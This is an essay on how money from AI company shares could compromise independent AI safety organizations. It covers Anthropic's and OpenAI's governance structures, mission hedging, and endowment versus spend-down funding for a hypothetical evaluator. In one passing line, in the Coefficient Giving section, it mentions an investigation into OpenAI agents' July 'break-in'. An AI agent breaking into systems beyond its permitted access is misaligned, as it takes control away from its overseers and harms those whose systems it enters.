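Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, describes two groups with power over the board. A company owned by the co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are "financially disinterested," elects a majority of the directors. According to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders elect the other three through their control of the general vote.

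The trust's members appoint one another to one-year terms, renewable indefinitely, and one of its five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The four trustees are the economist Ben Bernanke, Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Anthropic describes their experience as covering global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

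Independent safety researchers may get little from the Fund. Anthropic wrote that it keeps its safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. Its main example of a use for the Fund is helping workers displaced by AI. It has also ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Mowshowitz notes that shareholders should expect no dividends, so the Fund would have to sell shares to make cash grants, and Anthropic's board would have a say in when it sold.

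### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

At OpenAI, a charity chooses the company's board. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) describes the original arrangement, in which a nonprofit parent had undisputed control, investors' returns were capped, and managers had to put safety before profit. OpenAI announced in late 2024 that it would change this arrangement, and critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene.

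The restructuring of October 2025 gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 percent of the company. That was worth about $130 billion at the time, and the Foundation will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Before letting the deal proceed, the two attorneys general obtained conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
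- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.
- At least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of that committee, may not sit on the company's board.

These conditions protect decisions about OpenAI's models more than they protect the Foundation's grantees. Most of the Foundation's directors can still sit on the company's board. If Northgate took the Foundation's money and then published a damaging evaluation of an OpenAI model, some of the people deciding on Northgate's next grant would also be responsible for the company it had criticized.

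### Four kinds of dependence on a share price

People often describe an organization as "funded by AI money" without distinguishing how the money reaches it. Suppose the company's shares lose half their value:

| Northgate's position | Effect of the fall | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| It owns the shares | Its fund halves at once | Nobody, though a lock-up can delay a sale |
| It gets grants from someone who owns them | Its grants shrink later, if the funder cuts them | The funder |
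| It has cash from shares already sold | None, because the buyer bears the loss | Nobody |
| It has a pledge of shares | The promise is worth half as much | The donor, usually without legal consequences |

Northgate never gains from the fall in share price, though short sellers and perhaps rival companies do. An evaluator with a stake in a rival would have the opposite bias. Only an organization holding cash has no financial stake in the price.

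A donor-advised fund combines these positions. If an Anthropic employee puts shares in an account and the provider sells them, a later fall in the share price does not shrink the account. But the employee still advises on who gets the money, so Northgate depends on the employee's goodwill, though no longer on the share price. The Public Benefit Fund is currently closest to a pledge, since Anthropic has made a commitment but still owns the Fund.

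### A worked example

Suppose Northgate, a safety organization, gets $6 million of its $10 million budget from a foundation. The foundation has $900 million in one AI company's shares and $100 million in bonds, and each year it gives away 5 percent of the total, or $50 million. Northgate tests the company's newest model and finds a serious flaw.

If the report lowers the share price by 1 percent, the foundation's assets fall by $9 million and its annual grants by $450,000. Northgate's proportional share of that cut is $54,000, about 0.5 percent of its budget. If the report causes a scandal and the price falls by 20 percent, the foundation's grants fall to $41 million and Northgate loses $1.08 million, enough to pay several researchers.

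An outside report will rarely move a trillion-dollar company's share price by 20 percent. I would worry more that the foundation's directors, who have just lost money, can refuse to renew any of the $6 million. The share price matters more when it rises. If it doubles, the foundation's grants rise to $95 million and Northgate could hope for $11.4 million, so anyone at Northgate who wants to expand would have a reason to want the company to prosper.

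An organization that owns its shares outright no longer depends on a funder, but its budget still depends on the company's share price. If Northgate held $120 million in the company's stock and paid out 5 percent a year, a 20 percent fall in the stock would reduce its annual payout by $1.2 million. If it had sold the shares and bought an index fund with 2 percent of its assets in the company, the same fall would reduce the payout by $24,000.

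### Evidence of pressure

On November 18, the day before the listing, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the signers.

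That month, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, said some groups privately backed the statement but were afraid to sign it. He was well placed to know, since people who decline to sign usually tell whoever asked them why. But he had an interest in showing that support was wider than the list of names, and he has advised xAI, a rival of Anthropic. Groups that are afraid to sign are unlikely to confirm it publicly, so outsiders cannot easily check his account.

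Fear need not have been about money, since groups that test AI models also depend on Anthropic for access to them. Others may have disagreed with the statement. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is reckless but more careful than its competitors might find a statement about Anthropic alone unfair. The signers were a mixed group, and some had their own commercial interests. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that they included Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of an advocate of faster AI development.

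The list includes two heads of safety nonprofits, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tegmark's institute takes no money from AI companies, which fits the idea that financial independence makes criticism easier. But an institute that already distrusts AI companies is more likely both to refuse their money and to sign a statement against one of them.

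In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, partly over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The firing had endangered an upcoming sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Employees had other motives too, including loyalty to Altman and an offer of jobs at Microsoft. Still, the board formally controlled the company and could not enforce its decision against people whose savings depended on the company's value.

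### Holding the shares as a hedge

Some investors think a safety fund should hold AI shares on purpose. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran made the general argument in a 2019 paper on foundations that invest in companies they object to. A climate foundation that owns oil shares has more money when oil companies prosper, which is when it has the most damage to counteract. This strategy, called "mission hedging", implies holding more shares in the objectionable company than an ordinary investor would.

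A simple version shows what the argument depends on. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI advances quickly and AI shares gain 60 percent. In the other, progress stalls and they lose 60 percent. The average return is zero, so a normal investor has no reason to buy. Let a given increase in safety spending be worth *k* times as much in the fast future as in the slow one, with diminishing returns to spending in both. If the fund's benefit grows with the logarithm of its wealth, the best share *x* to put in AI stocks maximizes

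½ *k* ln(1 + 0.6*x*) + ½ ln(1 − 0.6*x*)

which gives *x* = (*k* − 1) / (0.6(*k* + 1)).

| Value of safety spending in the fast future, relative to the slow one (*k*) | Best share in AI stocks |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −56% (a bet against them) |
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 56% |

If spending matters twice as much in the fast future as in the slow one (*k* = 2), a $200 million fund would put $111 million into AI shares. It would end up with $267 million in the fast future, twice the $133 million it would have in the slow one.

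The result therefore depends on *k*, and there are good reasons to think it could be below 1. If AI advances quickly, there may be no time to hire and train people with the new money. Anthropic's founders, its staff and the OpenAI Foundation will also have the most to give when AI shares are high, so an extra dollar from Northgate's fund would add less then. A fund with no AI shares could do more good by keeping researchers employed after a crash, when other funders were cutting back. Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruistic donors, built a preliminary model in 2022 and tentatively concluded that an extra dollar would do better in ordinary investments than in a mission hedge.

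Share prices are also a poor measure of danger. If a company's model causes a serious accident, its shares will probably fall just as safety work becomes more urgent. A company can also fail while a less careful competitor advances quickly. Holding shares in several AI companies would reduce the second problem but not the first.

The model also leaves out how holding the shares affects the holder's judgment. That omission might be tolerable for a grantmaker that funds a hundred projects and has no part in their conclusions, but it is a serious defect for an organization whose product is its opinion of companies it owns shares in. If a grantmaker hedges and then funds Northgate, Northgate is in the same position as the grantee in the worked example.

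### Selling the shares and giving the cash

To end the financial tie to the AI company, the donor usually sells the shares and gives the proceeds to a charity, or gives the shares to a charity that sells them. The charity then buys a broad mix of investments. If the gift is irrevocable and unrestricted, the charity is no longer exposed to the share price and the donor can't stop the money. I find this defense convincing as far as Northgate's finances are concerned.

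However, Northgate may still hope for a second gift, and many of its friends and former colleagues may work at the company that made its donors rich. Raising money from many people helps only partly. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and expects midsize donors to matter a great deal. But if those donors all work at one company, a fall in its share price would affect them all at once, and so might a harsh report about the company, although some employees might welcome one.

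### Coefficient Giving and Redwood Research

Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research, the nonprofit that OpenAI asked to help investigate its agents' July break-in, is a more complicated case. Coefficient's founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that in 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit, which they have not named, so that they would not profit personally.

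Redwood was therefore investigating the main competitor of a company that its funder's founders had invested in. In principle, this could push Redwood to be harsh on OpenAI, although a scandal about AI agents might hurt Anthropic's shares too. If Redwood were evaluating Anthropic, the worry would be that it was too gentle. In addition, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later went to work for the company.

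None of this is evidence that anyone influenced Redwood's findings. The couple made a real sacrifice by giving up their personal profit, but they may still advise the nonprofit that now holds the shares, so it is unclear who can stop the funding. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That is still mostly a forecast for Redwood, because the grant came before Anthropic went public and Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. So far Redwood depends more on one funder's judgment than on the price of AI shares.

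### The Future of Life Institute's rule and Jaan Tallinn

The Future of Life Institute refuses money from governments, large technology companies and AI companies, naming Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Its rule against company money would not obviously exclude a gift from someone who became rich by owning shares in those companies.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the Institute's five directors and a past donor to it, led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. A stake bought then would have been worth many times more by the listing, although he may have sold or given away some of it. The Institute discloses his board seat and past gifts on its website but does not mention Anthropic in that passage.

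Conflict-of-interest policies at American charities usually cover transactions, such as hiring a director's company, but seldom cover opinions. If the Institute's board reviewed a campaign for a law that would slow Anthropic down, a standard policy might not require an investor on the board to leave the room, even though the vote could affect his wealth far more than a consulting contract would.

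Tallinn's record does not suggest that the investment has silenced him or the Institute. He signed the Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which would have applied to Anthropic. His fellow director Tegmark signed the November statement against the company. But readers could better judge the Institute's work on Anthropic if the page that lists Anthropic as an unacceptable donor also listed directors' holdings in the company.

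The rule bans donations from AI companies but not investments in them. The Lightcone Foundation, the affiliate that now pays for most of the Institute's work, held stakes in private companies in 2022, and the rule alone would not stop it from owning shares in AI companies.

### Rules for shares in AI companies

Employees' personal shareholdings can create a stronger incentive than their organization's holdings. Suppose a researcher with $3 million of Anthropic stock leaves the company for a job at Northgate that pays $200,000 a year. The 7 percent rise from the offer price to the close on November 20 would have been worth more than $210,000 to them. A similar fall after a critical report would cost them about as much as they earn in a year, while Northgate might lose nothing.

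Northgate could require anyone who works on evaluations, and their spouses, to sell shares in the companies they evaluate, while allowing index funds. Staff who can't yet sell because of a lock-up could work on something else. Northgate would lose some good candidates under this rule, because AI companies pay experienced researchers largely in shares and former employees may expect the price to keep rising. Anthropic accepts a similar loss of candidates in choosing trustees for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who must have no financial interest in the company.

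Directors should disclose their holdings and abstain from decisions about companies in which they own shares, including what Northgate publishes about them. The board could instruct an outside manager in advance to sell donated shares as soon as the law and any lock-up allow. Northgate could also publish, alongside each evaluation, how much of its budget comes from people or foundations with large stakes in the company being evaluated. Funders might not want to disclose their stakes, so Northgate would have to make disclosure a condition of accepting a grant.

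## Perpetual funds, spend-down funds and multi-year reserves

A donor who sells AI shares and gives Northgate the cash still has to decide how long the money should last. The donor could fund a perpetual endowment, a spend-down fund that Northgate would use up by a set date, or a reserve of a few years' spending that Northgate would keep in the bank while grants cover its ordinary costs.

### What each year of freedom costs

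Suppose a fund *F* earns a return *r* a year after inflation and fees, and pays out a budget *B* at the end of each year. It runs out after *n* years:

*n* = −ln(1 − *rF*/*B*) / ln(1 + *r*)

Setting the fund *F* equal to the present value of *n* yearly payments of the budget *B*, *F* = *B*(1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)/*r*, where *r* is the yearly rate of return, and solving for *n* gives the number of years the fund will last. If the yearly return *rF* covers the whole budget, the formula gives no finite answer because the fund never runs out.

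A $500 million fund that earns 5 percent a year could pay out $46 million annually, about what the Future of Life Institute spent in 2025, for about 16 years. Its return would cover $25 million of the first year's budget, and the rest would come from principal. At a 4.5 percent payout, the same fund would pay $22.5 million a year indefinitely, about half as much.

At a 3 percent return the fund would last 13 years instead of 16, and at 7 percent it would last 21. An early loss does more damage than a low return. If the fund lost 30 percent in its first year and earned 5 percent a year afterward, it would run out after nine years. The perpetual version would survive the same loss but would have to cut its payout to about $15 million. A spend-down fund therefore needs to hold several years of its budget in cash or short-term bonds.

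For Northgate's $10 million budget, again with a 5 percent return, the three forms compare as follows:

| | Three-year reserve | Twenty-year spend-down fund | Perpetual fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost now | About $30 million, held mostly in cash | $125 million | $200 million |
| How long the freedom lasts | Three years from the day funders leave | About 18 years, if raising new money takes two | Indefinitely, if returns hold up |
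| Who reviews the work | Funders, at each renewal | The board, then new funders near the end | The board |

The reserve costs the least and preserves the most outside scrutiny. Funders still examine Northgate's work while grants pay its bills, but a funder who leaves in anger cannot force layoffs that year. For the price of one perpetual fund, a donor could give six organizations like Northgate a three-year reserve. A fifty-year fund would cost $183 million, so a donor considering one could make it perpetual for another $17 million.

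AIDS organizations faced this choice in the 1990s. According to *Charitable Endowments* (1997), an American law review article, one group hoped an endowment would reassure wealthy donors that it was stable, while others thought major donors wanted to see their money used. One organization compromised on a $2 million reserve. Around the same time, effective drug combinations changed what many of these groups needed to do, and a group could adapt more easily with a reserve than with a fund tied to one service.

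### Rosenwald's case against perpetuity

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, was the best-known opponent of perpetual endowments. In April 1928 he told the trustees of his foundation, the Rosenwald Fund, to spend all its principal and income within 25 years of his death. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade* describes his May 1929 essay, "The Principles of Public Giving".

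Rosenwald argued mainly that the purposes of charitable funds go out of date. For example, he cited a fund for travelers stranded in St. Louis on their way west by covered wagon; the fund sat unused after the railroads came. He also thought trustees of large funds tended to hoard, and he expected later generations to meet their own needs. In a January 1929 article quoted in JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929), he predicted that those generations would be "every bit as humane and enlightened" as his own.

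He did not want trustees to spend recklessly. His essay recommended letting them spend up to 5 or 10 percent of the capital each year, on top of the income, if they saw a good use for it. A fund that spent 10 percent of its capital every year would lose half its value in under seven years, but trustees who preferred to wait could leave the capital alone.

A. Lawrence Lowell, Harvard's president, was less sure that future donors would be as generous. Another correspondent pointed out that many donors want a monument to themselves and that no argument about efficiency would persuade them. Most donors continued to create perpetual foundations, though the Rosenwald Fund closed in 1948, well before its deadline.

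In 1969, Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed limiting foundations to 25 years. The Senate rejected this, but Congress set a minimum payout of 6 percent, which it cut to 5 percent in 1976. *Perpetuity or Bust*, a guide for foundation boards by Mintz and Hagle, describes a study of hypothetical foundations between 1950 and 1998. After 19 years, a foundation that paid out 5 percent a year was giving more annually than one that paid out 6 percent, because its fund had shrunk less.

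That comparison overstates the benefit of patience, because the first foundation also has to make up for 19 years of smaller grants. With a steady 5 percent return after inflation, its total giving would take about 39 years to catch up. An AI safety donor who chooses the lower payout rate is betting that grants in the 2060s will matter about as much as grants now.

A perpetual fund can also outgrow its purpose. By 1999, the Hershey trust had built up more than $850 million in unspent income because a school with a limited number of pupils could not use it all, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Immortality for Foundations Can Pose Big Challenges in Shifting Times*.

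### Two foundations with closing dates

Chuck Feeney founded the Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982 and later decided that it should spend all its money. It gave away more than $8 billion, made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, according to the foundation's *Our Story*. It used its last four years to monitor its grants and publish what it had learned.

One of Atlantic Philanthropies' last big projects was the Atlantic Fellows, seven leadership programs meant to continue after the foundation closed. A foundation that shuts down still has to decide how long its grantees' money should last. If Northgate relied on such a foundation, it would want the foundation's final grant to be a reserve.

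Bill Gates (2025) also set a closing date, announcing that the Gates Foundation would close on December 31, 2045, after spending more than $200 billion. Its first charter had said it would close several decades after its founders' deaths. Gates wrote that there were too many urgent problems to hold on to the money. RBC-Ukraine's *Bill Gates announces 2045 closure of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* (2025) quotes his estimate that a "forever foundation" would have to cut its spending from $9 billion a year to $6 billion.

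Gates's plan for his foundation to spend $10 billion a year for twenty years looks cautious. The foundation had $77 billion, and Gates promised a further $107 billion, according to Associated Press' *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025). If all $184 billion were available at once and earned 5 percent after inflation, the foundation could spend almost $15 billion a year over that period. If the money only kept up with inflation, it could still spend $9.2 billion a year. However, much of the money will arrive later, and Gates says the total depends on markets and inflation.

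A living donor who can bring a fund's closing date forward can perhaps also postpone it, so grantees have a reason to stay on good terms with him.

### The case for waiting

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that many donors should wait before giving. He reasons that most people would rather have a benefit now than later, and interest partly compensates them for waiting. A donor who cares equally about people alive now and later receives that compensation without minding the wait.

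*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* gives an example in which investments return 7 percent a year and investors discount their own future welfare by 2 percent a year, which is their "rate of pure time preference" (RPTP). The cost of helping someone then rises by only 5 percent a year, so a patient donor does 2 percent more good by waiting a year. If that held for 35 years, the donor would do twice as much good by waiting.

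On this view, a patient donor should start spending when patient donors have become so rich, relative to impatient ones, that the field as a whole is spending too slowly, or when an unusually good opportunity is about to disappear. US law limits the strategy of waiting, since a private foundation generally has to distribute 5 percent a year.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who invest it in an index fund themselves. If recipients can save the money themselves, a donor who holds it back to invest for them overrides their choice about when to spend it. The same reasoning favors giving Northgate unrestricted money early, since its board can then decide how much to save, though the board could also save for its own comfort.

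Rosenwald and Trammell disagree partly about what future donors will do, but both positions depend on whether good giving opportunities will still exist later. For AI safety, that depends on when very capable AI arrives.

### What short AI timelines change

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the model, one funder controls all the field's money and buys research and influence over AI developers, which together make the world better prepared. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

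They concluded that the field should spend between 5 and 35 percent of its capital a year. The highest rate applies if AGI will probably arrive around 2030 and making it safe is hard. If AGI was expected around 2040 and the difficulty was medium, the best rate in their model was about 12 percent. At medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39 percent better than spending a steady 4 percent a year if AGI was expected around 2030, but only 12 percent better if it was expected around 2050.

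In the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, by contrast, the best spending rate never exceeded 5 percent a year, even with an early AGI date. The paper says its model is wrong but may still be right in the ways that matter. The other model recommends up to seven times that maximum, so a donor should use both to find out which assumptions matter. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* lists some of them: few good projects can absorb money now, excellent ones will appear just before AGI, and money will still be useful afterwards.

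The main difficulty for a single organization is absorbing the money. If Northgate had $200 million, spending 35 percent of it in the first year would mean finding uses for $70 million, seven times its budget. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 should probably fund many organizations for a few years each, and would have little reason to endow any of them.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its publisher calls rough, compares scenarios where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that researchers who can start work immediately should probably focus on 2027, because the risk is high and few others are working on it. For funders, 2035 looks better because new organizations will have had time to grow by then, and donors may be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers working under human control.

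Other writers think donors should hurry whatever the date. In December 2025, Kaufman, in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, expected that money from Anthropic's employees would soon leave good projects short of staff instead of funds, so early donations that helped them grow would be worth more. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late, since organizations need years to build credibility. If the money from Anthropic's employees arrives, organizations that have already grown will be best able to use it. But if most new money comes from people who own AI shares, money without that tie will become relatively scarcer, and Northgate would have a reason to save some of its money.

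A board that is unsure about timelines can set a spend-down date and revise it later. Suppose Northgate has $77 million, enough for its $10 million budget for ten years, and reviews the plan after five, when about $43 million is left. If the decisive period seems to have come, it could spend $16 million a year for three years. If AGI still looks decades away, it could spend about $3.5 million a year for twenty more years. A 4.5 percent payout from the start would also have provided about $3.5 million a year. Compared with that payout, the twenty-year option gives Northgate nearly three times as much to spend in the first five years but leaves nothing after year 25.

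### Outside checks without a veto

A spend-down date means Northgate will eventually have to return to outside funders, but a bad research program could waste a lot of money before then. Donors and boards have tried several ways to give outsiders some power earlier without letting funders decide what researchers publish.

The founding documents can let other institutions choose the trustees. The bodies that award the Nobel Prizes appoint the trustees who elect the Nobel Foundation's board, and they have a reason to choose well because the foundation's returns pay for their prizes. A similar arrangement failed at the Bishop Estate in Hawaii, where the founder's will had the justices of the state's supreme court choose the trustees. The justices had no stake in how well the trust was run, and their appointees, who came to include former leaders of both houses of the legislature, came to look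 like recipients of political rewards. If universities or scientific academies chose Northgate's trustees, indifference would be a greater danger than corruption, since a busy academy might appoint whoever the director suggested.

Term limits stop a group of friends from running an organization for decades. When Rosenwald set the Fund's closing date, he and Edwin Embree, its president, also limited trustees to six consecutive years but exempted themselves. Embree ran the Fund for twenty years, until it closed. Limits that apply only to trustees can make a long-serving president more powerful, because newer trustees know less and have to rely on what the president tells them. Term limits also achieve little if departing trustees choose their own replacements.

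External reviews can assess the quality of research, which regulators seldom do. Independent experts evaluate each institute in Germany's Leibniz Association at least every seven years, and the association publishes the results. The Hamburg institute HWWA lost its public funding at the end of 2006 after a poor evaluation. The threat of losing funding makes institutes take the reviews seriously, whereas an endowed Northgate could publish a damning report and change nothing. Its founding terms could require the board to respond in writing and give the reviewers some power, such as naming two trustees after a second bad report. Reviewers would also be hard to find, since AI safety is a small field and many of the people in it work for AI companies or Northgate's competitors.

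A closing date with an option to renew forces someone to decide whether an organization deserves to continue. The BBC works under a royal charter that the British government usually renews about every ten years, and the current one runs to the end of 2027. The BBC's bargaining position weakens as renewal approaches. In 2015, before the last renewal, it agreed to take on the cost of free television licenses for people over 75, which the government had been paying. A donor who decided whether to renew Northgate's fund could put the same pressure on Northgate. Northgate's own board would almost always vote to continue. An outside panel named in the original terms would be a better judge, especially if any money left when the fund closed had to go to other safety charities and not to the donor or the panel's own institutions.

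A donor can also commit to a gift irrevocably but pay it in stages, with conditions fixed in advance. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett promised yearly gifts of Berkshire Hathaway shares to the Gates Foundation for the rest of his life. The gifts would continue only if Bill or Melinda Gates was alive and active in running the foundation, the gifts still qualified as charitable, and the foundation spent each gift on top of 5 percent of its own assets. Buffett could check these conditions without judging individual grants, but they would not have stopped the foundation from spending the money badly. The first condition also made billions of dollars depend on two people, and on only one after Melinda French Gates left in 2024.

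A donor could put $77 million into a separate charity that would release $10 million a year to Northgate, provided that Northgate published its accounts and its latest external review, and took no money from AI companies. Any payment that Northgate failed to earn would go to another safety organization, so the donor would gain nothing by withholding it. The donor would need to put in the whole sum at the start, because Northgate might never receive later installments if the donor went bankrupt. The conditions have to be simple enough for an accountant to check. If one of them required "high-quality research", whoever judged the quality could block the payment.
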